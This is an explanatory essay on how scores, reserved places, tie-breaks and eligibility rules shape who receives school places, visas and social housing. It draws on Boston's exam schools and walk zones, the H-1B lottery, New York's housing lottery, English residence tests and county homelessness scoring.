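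In November 2025 the school committee voted 4–2 to change the rule again for entry in 2026. Under the new version, described in WBUR's *Boston School Committee approves changes to exam school admissions* (2025), a fifth of the places go to the best applicants in the whole city, and the tiers share the other 80%. The rule also drops the bonus for high-poverty schools and reduces the one for pupils without stable housing. The proposal cut the housing bonus from 15 points to 10, according to Citizen Portal, which covers local government meetings.

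| Share of invitations | 2020–21, before the changes | After four years of tiers | Simulation of the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 25% | Expected to fall |
| White | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Asian | 21% | 20% | Not reported |

Black pupils made up 30% of the district and Hispanic pupils 42%, so both groups were underrepresented even with the tiers. In the school district's simulation, the new rule would undo most of the gain for Black pupils and about half of the loss for white pupils, but families may apply differently under the new rule.

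The superintendent, Mary Skipper, defended the change by saying that where pupils lived could make it "sometimes mathematically impossible" for a qualified applicant to get a place. This can happen when a bonus is added to scores that have a maximum. Suppose grades and tests give at most 100 points and a school bonus adds 10. If applicants who have the bonus and scored above 90 without it fill all the places in a tier, the cutoff is above 100, and someone without the bonus can't get a place even with perfect marks.

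### Counting race in King County's housing list

King County, which includes Seattle, considered race when it ranked homeless people for housing, unlike Boston's tiers. Barnett reports in *New Standards for Housing Homeless, Aimed at Addressing Racial Bias* that in October 2020 the county stopped relying on the VI-SPDAT and instead gave priority to older people, people of colour and people with conditions that made COVID-19 more dangerous. Officials took this information from existing records and no longer asked applicants about drugs, violence or sex work.

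In the first year and a half, the Black share of households in the priority pool rose from 27% to 49%, while the white share fell from 32% to 11%. Among families with children, the white share fell from 27% to 6%. The average age of single adults in the pool rose from 41 to 61, because seven of the eight tiers counted being 65 or over.

The county changed how it treated race, age and illness at the same time, so these figures don't show what the race criterion did by itself. They also count people given priority, some of whom may never have been housed. Mental illness and addiction no longer counted towards priority, so middle-aged people with schizophrenia but no physical illness, including Black people, had a much worse chance of getting it than before.

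### What US law allows

The leading American case on race bonuses concerns the University of Michigan, whose main undergraduate college scored applicants out of 150 and normally admitted those with at least 100 points. It gave 20 points to every Black, Hispanic or Native American applicant. An A average in high school earned 20 points more than a B average, and a perfect score on the national admissions test earned 12.

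In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) the Supreme Court struck this down. US courts apply "strict scrutiny" to any official use of race, so it must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly tailored to it. The Court held that an automatic 20 points was not narrowly tailored, because it decided the outcome for almost every minimally qualified minority applicant without anyone considering the individual. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it allowed Michigan's law school to weigh race as part of a review of each applicant. Universities could therefore use race if they did not assign it a fixed number of points. Justice Ginsburg argued in her *Gratz* dissent that an open preference was better than one achieved through "winks, nods, and disguises". As at St George's, outsiders can check a written number more easily than a reader's overall impression.

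*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ruled out most of that approach too. The Court ruled against the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It held that the systems had aims too vague for a court to measure, used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end date. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected her life, but only as evidence of a personal quality, such as courage. It may not use essays to restore the old racial preference.

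The case was about universities, but the Constitution's limits on racial classification bind every public body, and a federal statute applies similar limits to private bodies that take federal money. A housing score that gives priority to people of colour would therefore face strict scrutiny, and a general wish to offset racial inequality would probably not justify it. The Court does accept remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The kidney credits come closer to this than King County's rule did, because a hospital must show from a patient's own records that the race coefficient delayed her. Showing that delay does not establish whether the old equation was illegal.

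US courts have been more willing to accept substitutes for race, such as neighbourhood or school, than the use of race itself. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia selective school's rule that reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school. The Asian American share of offers had fallen from 73% to 54%. The court found no disproportionate harm because 54% was still above these pupils' share of applicants, which was about 49%. A comparison with the previous year's offers would have shown a large disproportionate harm. Another appeals court used similar reasoning later that year to uphold Boston's zip code plan.

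The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, in February and December 2024. Justices Alito and Thomas dissented both times, and Alito argued that the appeals courts' approach would allow deliberate discrimination against any group as long as it still did well. The Court's refusals did not settle the law nationally. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned bodies that receive federal money against choosing places or institutions mainly for their racial make-up. A neighbourhood rule is therefore legally safest when officials can show that they adopted it to reach poor applicants and the record contains no evidence that they were aiming for particular racial shares.

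### Arguments for and against group adjustments

One argument for adjusting scores is that it can make them more accurate. If pupils from poor schools later do better than pupils from rich schools with the same marks, the marks understate the ability of the pupils from poor schools, and adding the difference to their scores would correct the error. Following pupils after admission can test this. The kidney coefficient was also said to improve accuracy, and it stayed in use for more than 20 years on weak evidence, so claims of this kind should be checked regularly against outcomes.

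Adjustments can also compensate people for a known wrong or change who gets access to an institution. Stephen Alkins, who voted against Boston's new rule, called the exam schools "gateways to better outcomes" that had long been closed to many pupils. This argument applies even if the marks are accurate, but it depends on the pupils benefiting once admitted. Rachel Skerritt, a former head of one of the schools who voted for the change, stressed that the schools teach an accelerated course. She wanted the district to raise standards for all its pupils over the longer term. A technical argument for adjustments is that using group membership in a score can sometimes narrow gaps in outcomes that would remain if the score ignored it.

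The main objection is that an individual may differ greatly from the group average. Ofqual's formula underrated strong pupils at weak schools, and a bonus errs the other way when it goes to someone who does not need it. Michigan gave its 20 points to Black applicants whether their parents were surgeons or cleaners. The Paris bonus goes to a well-off child at a poor collège but not to a poor child at a well-off one, although the poor child may qualify for the separate scholarship bonus.

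In Paris this was partly deliberate. A presentation by the Observatoire Parisien de la Mixité sociale et de la Réussite Éducative (2022), a city body that monitors social mixing in schools, lists rewarding families who accept a mixed collège among the reform's aims. If the bonus keeps better-off families in such schools, their poorer classmates may also benefit. But a bonus attached to a school also rewards families who can choose a school with the bonus in mind. One Boston father told the school committee that parents began "school shopping" for the bonus as early as the fifth grade.

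Neighbourhood tiers have a similar weakness. Within each tier Boston still ranks pupils by grades and test scores, so in a poor area with some better-off families, those families' children may get most of the places. Using smaller areas would reduce this problem. So would using each family's own income, but applicants would then have to prove it. Public reports usually break down places by race or tier, so readers can't tell whether the poorest families in each group are getting any.

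## Cutoffs, reserved places and the order of filling them

The number of places a group gets from a bonus also depends on everyone else's scores. A public body that wants a definite number can instead divide the places among groups, as Boston did with its exam-school tiers. Many housing schemes set aside flats for local residents or disabled people. The number of reserved places is usually public, but it is a poor guide to how many extra places the group receives.

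### Strict ranking and proportional shares

Moon and Guha compare two ways of dividing places among categories of applicants. Strict ranking works down from the top category, with a lottery in the one where supply runs out. With $B$ places, a person in category $i$ has the chance

$$P_i=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{B-H_i}{n_i}\right)\right),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of people in the category and $H_i$ the number in higher ones. Under proportional shares, each category gets a fixed fraction $v_i$ of the places, and the chance is

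$$P_i=\min\left(1,\ \frac{v_i B}{n_i}\right).$$

When the top category grows, its extra members take places from people further down under strict ranking, but only from others in their own category under proportional shares. For example, if a category of 10 people is entitled to 8 places, each person has an 80% chance of getting one, which falls to 40% if the category doubles in size.

Suppose 200 homeless people want housing, 60 of them in a priority category and 140 in an ordinary one. They belong to two groups of 100, and the priority category includes 50 people from Group X and 10 from Group Y. The proportional rule gives each category half of the places.

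| Places | Strict ranking: X | Y | Ratio | Proportional shares: X | Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 75% | 55% | 1.4 | 73% | 52% | 1.4 |
| 60 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% | 24% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 5% | 1% | 5 | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.5 |

The absolute gap between two groups is the difference between their receipt rates, and the ratio is one rate divided by the other. When supply falls from 60 places to 6, the absolute gap under strict ranking shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4, but members of X are still five times as likely as members of Y to get a place. The absolute gap is always small when very few people in either group get a place.

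Under strict ranking, the ratio of group X's receipt rate to group Y's rises as supply shrinks, because the cuts fall first on the ordinary category, where most of group Y is. Once only priority applicants get places, the ratio stays at the share of X in the priority category divided by the share of Y in that category, here 50% divided by 10%. The ratio is also very sensitive to supply when one group's receipt rate is near zero. In Moon and Guha's example, two groups have rates of 40% and 1%. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the ratio falls from 40 to about 20, while the absolute gap stays at 39 points.

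Moon and Guha also applied both rules to the shelter population of a large North American city in October 2024. Strict ranking put families ahead of single adults, and the proportional rule gave families 70% of the places. Neither rule used refugee status, but refugees were more often in families. With places for 5% of the population, strict ranking gave places to 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else, a gap of about one percentage point. Moon and Guha put refugees' relative advantage at 26% under strict ranking and 13% under proportional shares.

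They suggest that officials may find the small absolute gap acceptable, while a person waiting for a home is more likely to notice the ratio. They did not ask anyone in a shelter about this. But the measures do differ, since multiplying the absolute gap by a group's size gives a number of people, while the ratio compares two applicants' chances. A body that publishes only one can make the same allocation look mild or severe.

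The shelter figures come from a simplified model, not from records of who got housed. The model covers one round of allocation with fixed shares. Everyone in a category has the same chance, and places that a category can't use stay empty. Most real systems would pass those places on to other people, which could narrow or widen the gaps, depending on who got them.

### Filling reserved places first or last

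When a group has reserved places and its members can also compete for the open ones, someone has to decide which places to fill first. Suppose a school reserves two of its four seats for children from the neighbourhood, and a lottery ranks the eight applicants.

| Lottery rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives nearby | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
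| No reserve | Open seat | Open seat | Open seat | Open seat | | | | |
| Reserved seats filled first | Reserved seat | Open seat | Reserved seat | Open seat | | | | |
| Open seats filled first | Open seat | Open seat | Reserved seat | | Reserved seat | | | |

If the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to the children ranked 1 and 3, who would have got in anyway, so the same four children get seats as with no reserve. If it fills the open seats first, the child ranked 1 takes one of those, and the reserved seats go to the children ranked 3 and 5. The neighbourhood then has three of the four seats, and the child ranked 4 doesn't get one.

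A reserve filled first guarantees the group a minimum number of places, so it changes nothing if the group would have won that many in open competition. If the reserve is filled last, the group gets those places in addition to any it wins in open competition.

### Boston's walk zones

Boston used reserves like this for more than a decade, and most people did not realise how little effect the reserves had. In 1999, after the city stopped using race to assign school places, the school committee cut the share of seats for which children in a school's walk zone, the area around it, had priority from all to half. This was a compromise between families who preferred neighbourhood schools and families who wanted a choice across the city.

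Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, reran the assignments from 2009 to 2012 under different rules. These are their results for the kindergarten class that children enter at four:

| Rule | Applicants assigned to a school in their walk zone |
|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% |
| Priority for half the seats, filled first | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual rule | 47.2% |
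| Priority for half the seats, filled last | 54.8% |
| Priority for every seat | 57.4% |

Boston's actual rule was close to filling the walk-zone seats first, apart from an exception for some children with siblings at the school. Only 3% of applicants got a different result than they would have had with no walk-zone priority. Changing the order while keeping the 50–50 split would have moved results nearly three quarters of the way from no priority to full priority.

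Dur and colleagues trace the weak effect to two causes. Suppose a school has 100 seats, 50 of them reserved for the walk zone, and receives 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from outside it. If the school fills the reserved seats first, the 50 remaining neighbours are outnumbered by the 100 outsiders competing for the open seats. They also have the worst lottery numbers of all the neighbours, because those with better numbers already have seats. The open seats therefore go almost entirely to outsiders, and the neighbours end up with about 50 seats, the same as with no priority.

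A fresh lottery for the open seats would remove the second cause. The 50 remaining neighbours would be a third of the competitors and would win about 17 open seats, making 67 seats in total. Filling the open seats first would remove both causes. Neighbours would win about 25 open seats and then all 50 walk-zone seats, making 75 in total.

Filling a school's walk-zone seats later never reduces the number of neighbours at that school, but it can reduce the number across a city. Under the method Boston adopted in 2005, children who missed one school could apply to their next choice and displace others there. Dur and colleagues constructed a case with four schools in which filling the reserved seats later at one of them cut the number of children at neighbourhood schools from six to five. In Boston's data, the citywide number rose. *The Role of Precedence Order in Matching with Multi-Criteria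 Admissions* (2026) shows that under Boston's earlier method, which made every acceptance final at once, the criterion that comes later always gains at the school that changes its order, if families submit the same lists.

The city received the findings during a dispute about school assignment. In 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino had called for more children to attend schools near home, which puzzled many people, who thought children living nearby already had priority for half the seats. School officials recommended filling half the walk-zone seats first and half last, which would have put 50.7% of applicants in a walk-zone school. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional planning body, fought to keep the existing order. It argued that Black and Hispanic children relied more on good schools outside their walk zones, so any real advantage for children living near a school would hurt them.

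The mayor's advisory committee supported the existing order. Sönmez (*Minimalist Market Design*, 2024) recalls that he and a co-author then told the school committee that the rule misled the public about how much priority neighbours had. The superintendent, Carol Johnson, agreed that the priority was not getting more children into schools near home, although people may have thought it was. In March 2013 the committee abolished the priority for elementary and middle schools and adopted a system that limited each family's choices according to its address.

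Advocates of citywide choice had benefited from the old arrangement because they appeared to make a concession to their opponents while giving up almost nothing. The size of the reserve and the order in which places were filled mainly affected which children got their first choice, and made little difference to how many did.

### The H-1B visa lottery

Each year the US government issues 85,000 H-1B visas to skilled foreign workers whose employers apply for them. Under a 2004 law, 20,000 of these are for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university, and the other 65,000 are open to everyone. Congress did not say which to fill first. If $a$ of the $N$ applicants have such a degree and the agency fills the open visas first, they can expect

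$$20{,}000+65{,}000\,\frac{a}{N}$$

visas in total. If the agency fills the reserved visas first and uses a single lottery, they can expect

$$\max\left(20{,}000,\ 85{,}000\,\frac{a}{N}\right).$$

Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025), in *Immigration Lottery Design*, found that the government had used four rules since the law passed. They compared the rules by applying each to the average applicant pool for fiscal years 2013 to 2017, which had 55,900 applicants with an advanced American degree and 137,017 without one.

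| Fiscal years | Filled first | Rankings used | Visas for advanced-degree applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Open | One for both kinds | 38,834 |
| 2006 to 2008 | Reserved | One for both kinds | 24,630 |
| 2009 to 2019 | Reserved | Separate | 33,495 |
| From 2020 | Open | Separate | 38,834 |

Applicants with an advanced American degree were 29% of the total. Under the rule of 2006 to 2008, they would have received 29% of all 85,000 visas, the same as with no reserve. Filling the open visas first gives them about 14,000 more and leaves that many fewer for other applicants.

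The government made the last change deliberately, after a 2017 order from President Trump to favour the most skilled or best-paid workers, and announced in advance that it could add up to 5,340 advanced-degree workers. The two earlier changes had larger effects, but officials made them for administrative reasons and gave them little publicity. In 2005, for example, the agency had already allocated the open visas when the reserve came into force, so it had to fill the reserve last.

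Members of the public also tend to overlook the order in which places are filled. In an online experiment cited by Pathak and colleagues, about 40% of a representative American sample chose between reserve systems as if the order made no difference.

### New York's community preference

New York City allocates newly built subsidised flats by lottery and reserves some in each building for people who already live in the surrounding community district. The reservation policy dates from 1988. It covered 30% of the flats at first, under Mayor Ed Koch, and later 50%, according to The Real Deal's *City negotiating settlement in housing lottery case* (2023).

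The order of filling matters less here than it did in Boston, because residents of one district are probably a small part of the applicants in a citywide lottery. Suppose they are 5% of the applicants for 100 flats. Without a reserve, they would get about 5. With a 50% reserve, they would get 50 if staff filled the reserved flats first and 52 or 53 if staff filled them last, so the size of the reserve affects their share far more than the order does.

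In 2015, opponents sued in *Winfield v. City of New York*, arguing that the policy perpetuated racial segregation. Remapping Debate's *Cuomo seeks to reinvigorate housing segregation in NYC*, which takes their side, sets out the reasoning. New York's neighbourhoods are segregated, so a preference for people who already live in a district favours whichever racial group is largest there.

Suppose 80% of the applicants from one district are white, compared with 30% of applicants across the city. With no preference for local applicants, about 30% of the new tenants would be white. Reserving half the homes for applicants from the district would raise that to 55%, and reserving a fifth would raise it to 40%. In a mainly Black district, the same preference would favour Black applicants. Local preferences can help people stay in a poor area where rents are rising, but they can also keep outsiders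 from moving into a rich one.

The two sides settled in January 2024. Gothamist's *NYC agrees to limit local residents’ preference in affordable housing lotteries* (2024) reports that the city agreed to cut the preference to 20% of flats until April 2029. It then falls to 15%, according to the city housing department's account in Norwood News. The city did not admit fault and agreed to pay each of the two remaining plaintiffs $100,000, City Limits reports. The judge approved the terms without commenting on the arguments, according to The City (2024), so no court ruled on whether the 50% preference was illegal.

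Leah Goodridge, a member of the City Planning Commission, told City Limits that the settlement raised other questions about the lotteries, which often offer flats at rents that local people can't afford. A reserve of any size doesn't help residents who can't afford the rent.

The same lotteries also reserve flats for city employees. In August 2025 the New York City Mayor's Office (2025) announced that this share would rise from 5% to 10% and that military veterans would qualify too. Some applicants will qualify for both the local and the employee reserve. Suppose each reserve has one flat left, and the applicants are a city bus driver who lives in the district, a neighbour who does not work for the city, and a city clerk from another district. The driver ranks first for both flats. If she takes the local flat, the neighbour gets nothing, and if she takes the employees' flat, the clerk gets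 nothing.

*Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), which applies its theory to school places in Chile, examines conflicts of this kind. Suppose a rule fills as many reserved places as it can, and its results never depend on rejected applicants or unused eligibility. If it also settles the simplest conflict the same way every time, it must choose as if the two reserves had a fixed order. Staff who resolve such cases consistently are therefore following an order, even if it is unwritten.

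### Reserves that no single score can reproduce

Adjusting points can achieve the same result as some reserves, but *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* proves that no score can do so for others. A score places all applicants on a single scale. Everyone above a high cutoff is also above any lower one, so the groups defined by cutoffs always fit inside one another. One score can therefore represent reserves for disabled people and disabled veterans, but not reserves for disabled people and homeless people, because some disabled people have homes and some homeless people have no disability.

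The paper illustrates this with a housing score that gives 2 points each for disability, homelessness and a clean tenancy record, and 1 point each for being a veteran and for family status. A disabled person, a homeless person and a veteran with a qualifying family, all with clean records, apply for two flats. Each has 4 points, so each has a two-thirds chance of getting a flat. If the authority instead reserves one flat for a disabled person and one for a homeless person, both with clean records, the first two applicants are certain to get a flat and the veteran gets nothing.

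Changing the points can fix this case. With 3 points each for disability and homelessness, the disabled and homeless applicants would have 5 and the veteran 4. But suppose the next three applicants are two disabled veterans and one homeless person who is not a veteran, all with clean records. The veterans have 6 points each and the homeless applicant has 5, so both flats go to disabled people. The reserves would still give one flat to each category. Raising the points for homelessness would solve that case, but then two homeless veterans competing with one disabled person would get both flats.

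Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, prove a related result about search engine rankings. For a common measure of fairness between groups, scoring items one at a time can't always achieve the best trade-off between usefulness and fairness, even if the scorer knows exactly how relevant each item is and may add random variation. In their proof, each group has only one type of item, so a fixed score must always put the same group first. The better order depends on how many items from each group are in the pool, which a score for a single item can't take into account. In experiments, they came closer to the best trade-offs by scoring for usefulness alone and then rearranging the ranking. Reserved places are a simple version of that rearrangement, since staff count how many places each group has received.

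Reserves are not always fairer, though. The veteran in the housing example had as many points as the other two but lost any chance of a flat because no reserved category covered him.

### Breaking ties

When a score has few possible values, many applicants get the same total. The VI-SPDAT has only 18 possible scores, and Newham put most households in need into a single band. Another rule then has to decide among applicants tied at the cutoff, and that rule may allocate most of the places.

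Suppose a council has 10 flats to allocate. Four applicants have more than 8 points and 30 have exactly 8, so a tie-break decides who gets the remaining 6 flats. Of the 30 tied applicants, 15 are long-standing residents, 5 of them over 60, and 15 are recent arrivals, 1 of them over 60.

| Tie-break | Flats for long-standing residents | Flats for recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait | 6 | 0 |
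| Oldest applicant | 5 | 1 |
| Lottery, on average | 3 | 3 |

If these people could join the list only after moving to the district, the long-standing residents will have waited longest. Waiting time may have no weight in the published score, but here it decides more than half the allocation. Breaking ties by choosing the oldest applicant favours whichever group has more old people, even if age has nothing to do with the purpose of the flats. A lottery gives the two groups equal chances in this example because they have equal numbers of tied applicants. If one group had 25 of the 30 tied applicants, it could expect 5 of the 6 flats.

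Arrival time can also favour applicants with money or professional help. Before 2008 the H-1B programme ranked petitions by the day they arrived. For fiscal year 2006, applications for the open visas took about four months to reach the limit, but two years later enough arrived on the first day. Pathak and colleagues describe employers paying for express couriers, which delivered more than 150,000 petitions that day. Arrival dates could no longer separate the applicants, so a lottery broke the tie. The government then adopted a five-day application window and randomly ranked everyone who applied within it.

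Boston gave each child a single lottery number that applied at every school, so a child with a bad number was at a disadvantage everywhere. The single number also helped to cancel the effect of the walk-zone reserve, because the neighbours still competing for open seats after the reserved seats were filled were those with bad numbers. Using separate numbers for walk-zone and open seats would have treated neighbours more evenly, but in simulations by Dur and colleagues it raised the share of children left without a school by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points in the youngest class.

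## Eligibility rules and decisions made outside the score

Tie-breaks apply only to people who already have a score. Eligibility rules decide who gets one at all, and after the ranking, officials, landlords and applicants can all change who ends up with a place. For group $g$, let $q_g$ be the share of applicants who pass the eligibility rules, $s_g$ the share of those whom the score selects, and $f_g$ the share of those selected who actually receive the good. If nobody gets a place by another route, the receipt rate is

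$$R_g=q_g\,s_g\,f_g.$$

Suppose a score selects half of the eligible applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, 90% of applicants are eligible and 80% of those selected move in, so the receipt rate is 36%. In the second, 45% are eligible and 60% of those selected move in, so the receipt rate is 13.5%. Comparing only the score's selection rates among eligible applicants would not reveal this difference.

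### Who may join an English housing list

The Housing Act 1996 requires every English council to have an allocation scheme and to give "reasonable preference" to certain groups, including homeless people. It mostly leaves councils to decide who qualifies to join the housing waiting list. The usual tests, according to Shelter's *People who qualify for local authority housing*, include length of residence, rent arrears, antisocial behaviour and savings. A council may turn away individuals from a preferred group but may not exclude all or most of the group.

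About 89% of councils have a residence or local connection test, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Care leavers under 25, domestic abuse survivors and veterans to be exempt*. Government guidance recommends at least two years in the area, and some councils require much longer. Courts accept such tests in principle. The High Court let Lewisham turn away an overcrowded applicant who did not meet its five-year rule. Landmark Chambers' *R (Hillsden) v Epping Forest DC* reports a 2015 ruling that a council could have strict local rules without discretion to make exceptions.

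A residence test favours people who have been able to stay in one place. A refugee who came to Britain four years ago can't meet a requirement to have lived in a borough for ten years, and Irish Travellers are less likely than other people to meet it.

### Hillingdon's ten-year rule

Hillingdon, in west London, required ten years of continuous residence to join its housing list. Homeless households who did not meet this requirement could still join, but only in band D, which reduced their chances of an offer. Teresa Ward, an Irish Traveller, challenged the rule in the High Court and won. Mr Gullu, a Kurdish refugee of Turkish nationality, brought much the same challenge before a different judge and lost. The Court of Appeal heard both cases together in 2019.

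The judge in Gullu's case had compared him with one imagined newcomer, "a voluntary migrant from Yorkshire or France", who would also have failed the test. Nearly Legal's *But, it’s a long, long while…* (2019) explains why the Court of Appeal rejected this comparison. Indirect discrimination depends on comparing whole groups. If 70% of UK nationals and 20% of other applicants met a ten-year residence rule, the rule would disadvantage the other applicants even though many UK nationals also failed it. The group in Gullu's case was non-UK nationals, because being a refugee is not in itself a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010.

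Hillingdon argued that its scheme had "safety valves", such as an exception for hardship and offers made outside the normal process. The court answered that an exception that helps everyone equally leaves the gap between the groups unchanged, and that the council had no evidence that its exceptions had helped Travellers or foreign nationals in particular (Goudie 2019, *Allocation Policy*).

The council could still have kept the rule by justifying it. It needed to estimate how many more people would join the list under a shorter test and how far that would weaken its aim of rewarding long-term residents, and to explain why that would be unacceptable. It had done none of this, and its equality assessments of 2013 and 2016 had not considered either group. There was also no evidence that it had seriously considered a period shorter than ten years.

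The court declared that the rule indirectly discriminated and was unlawful unless justified, and that Hillingdon had not yet justified it. The ruling did not ban ten-year residence tests, but a council that wants one needs reliable figures on how many people from the affected group it keeps off the list, and how many of those it excludes because of the residence rule. The High Court had already rejected a further attempt by Hillingdon to justify the rule as it applied to Irish Travellers.

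### Later cases and the current exemptions

Hounslow, a neighbouring borough, settled a challenge to a similar rule. In April 2023 it had refused to let a refugee join its list because she had not lived there for five years. Fordham (2023), the judge in *BN, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Hounslow*, recorded the settlement, in which the council accepted that it had discriminated against her as a non-UK national and as a woman who had suffered gender-based violence. It agreed to review the test and meanwhile to stop applying it to refugees and to people who had fled such violence outside the home. Because the two sides agreed the terms, the case does not bind other councils.

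Residence tests also harm women who flee abuse, because these women often have to leave the area where they have built up their years of residence. In 2022 the High Court found that Adur council, on the south coast, had discriminated against women by keeping people with less than two years' residence out of its top two bands. Monckton Chambers' *Havering unlawfully excluded domestic abuse victim from social housing* (2024) describes a victim whom an east London council turned away under a six-year residence rule. The court held that the council had misread its own scheme.

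National regulations now exempt some groups from local connection tests. Homeless Link's *New regulations to remove local connection rules for care leavers* (2025) reports that veterans of the regular armed forces became exempt in December 2024, regardless of when they served, and that domestic abuse victims and care leavers under 25 followed on July 10, 2025. Some social tenants who need to move for work are exempt too. Refugees and Irish Travellers have no exemption of their own, so they depend on local exceptions or going to court.

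### A new score in Allegheny County

In August 2020 Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT, whose questions tended to give Black applicants lower scores, with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA). The AHA uses county records instead of an interview, and it does not use race. It produces a score from 1 to 10 by combining three predictions about the next 12 months: a jail stay, a publicly funded hospital stay for a mental health or addiction problem, and four or more publicly funded emergency visits.

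*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. It counts a client as served if a housing provider enrolled them, although enrolment did not guarantee a home.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before the change | 7.5 | 8.4 |
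| Average AHA score, after the change | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Black and white clients had similar scores under the new system, and decisions about whom to serve became linked to those scores. Before the change, a client's AHA score (which the researchers calculated afterwards) had no clear link to being served, after accounting for eligibility. After the change, each extra point raised the odds of being served by about a third. Yet the gap in service rates went from 3.0 to 3.7 percentage points, and white clients remained about 1.2 times as likely to be served as Black clients.

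Much of the remaining gap came from a fallback survey, the Alt-AHA. Staff had to use it when a client was new to the county's records, had recently moved to the county, did not live there consistently or was fleeing domestic violence. It consists of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted harm, and the higher of the two scores counts.

A fallback is useful because a sick person with no local records would otherwise look safe. But a survey score that can only raise a client's priority favours whichever group gets the survey more often. The two scores were uncorrelated among clients who had both. If two unrelated scores are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, one score averages 5.5 and the higher of the two averages 7.15.

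White clients had less information on record, so 24.5% of them took the survey, compared with 11.8% of Black clients. Missing information helped white clients here, whereas Black kidney patients with missing test results lost credit for waiting time. When the survey score counted, providers served 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients. The overall totals imply rates of about 20% for Black clients and just over 21% for white clients among everyone else, so more than half of the remaining gap came from cases decided by the survey.

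Eligibility explains part of this, because chronic homelessness, disability and veteran status affect which programmes a client can enter. White clients were more often chronically homeless (38.6% against 35.4%) and disabled, while Black clients were more often veterans. When these factors, age and sex were added to a model of who got served, a standard measure of fit rose from 0.03 to 0.28. Eligibility and personal characteristics therefore predicted who got served far better than the score did.

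Only 399 clients took the survey, too few to estimate how much of the racial gap among them would remain after adjusting for eligibility. The pandemic also changed the county's housing programmes just before the new score came into use. The researchers knew the system well, and one had led the development of the AHA, which they disclose as a possible conflict of interest.

### Prevention payments in the Bay Area

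A score can also favour Black applicants. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) analysed 54,769 applications to programmes that help people in the San Francisco Bay Area keep their homes, mostly by paying overdue rent. The programmes cover Oakland and five counties, and San Francisco received 78% of the applications.

An online form first screens out people who live outside the area, earn too much or, in most cases, have had no recent hardship. Nobody has data on the people it turns away. Those who pass answer 14 to 20 questions and get points for risks such as having no lease. Applicants who score above a local cutoff get priority, and so does anyone who has been homeless in the past two years. A caseworker then has to reach them, confirm that they qualify and collect documents.

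Applicants differ from the renters who might need help. They were more often Black (39% against 21%) and less often aged 62 or over (15% against 30%) than poor local renters who spend more than half their income on rent. In San Francisco, Asian people made up 31% of such renters and 17% of applicants. Language barriers or fear of government services may keep some people from applying. Black renters may apply more often because they are at greater risk of homelessness, but the renter data can't test this because it doesn't include past homelessness.

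The programmes gave priority to 61% of applicants. The rate was 67% for Black applicants, 49% for Asian applicants and 75% for those aged 18 to 24. Applicants who had recently been homeless got priority automatically, and recent homelessness was more common among Black and young applicants. However, 84% of recently homeless applicants would have reached the cutoff anyway. When San Francisco raised its cutoff from 8 points to 10 in 2023, the share of applicants with priority fell from 73% to 60%.

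By March 2026, only 54% of the people with priority had received money. Some no longer needed help, some had moved away, and others did not reply. Hispanic applicants got priority at about the average rate, but 60% of those with priority were paid, compared with 47% of white applicants with priority. Across both stages, 37 to 38% of Black, Hispanic and young adult applicants and of families with children were paid, compared with 33% of all applicants.

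The people at greatest risk can be the hardest to help in time. In Oakland, 37% of recently homeless applicants with priority were paid, compared with 55% of other applicants with priority. Among applicants with 21 points or more, 44% were paid, slightly below the rate for lower scores, though only 96 applicants scored that high. Some had probably lost their homes before staff processed their applications.

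The programmes also paid 5,941 people whose scores were below the cutoff, about a quarter of all recipients. Most were paid in San Francisco before 2023, probably because of emergency pandemic funding. Klingmann and Gross leave them out when they compare payments between groups, so the rates above count only people who got help through the ranking.

### Lost contact, refusals and offers outside the ranking

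Applicants can lose their place after scoring high enough. Allegheny County removes people from its waiting list if staff can't reach them for 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. Applicants may also turn down an offer, or be in hospital or jail when it comes. Even if a rule about missed calls applies equally to everyone, it favours people with a working phone and a fixed address.

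English councils often have to nominate applicants to housing associations, which own many of the subsidised homes and have their own rules. Zeitler (2020), in *Social housing*, describes how a mother of four challenged a charity in Hackney, east London, that houses Orthodox Jewish families. The council gave her priority because of the health of two of her children, but she could not get one of the charity's homes because she did not belong to that community. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the charity's policy was a lawful and proportionate way to address the disadvantage Orthodox Jewish families face in finding housing.

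The charity owned about 1% of the borough's 47,000 social homes, so the effect on other applicants was small. Zeitler wonders whether the court would have decided differently if the share had been larger. MHCLG's *Social Housing Bill to strengthen homelessness prevention and protect social housing stock* (2026), an announcement by England's housing ministry, promises councils new powers to refer homeless households to housing associations. It gives no figures on how often associations refuse council referrals.

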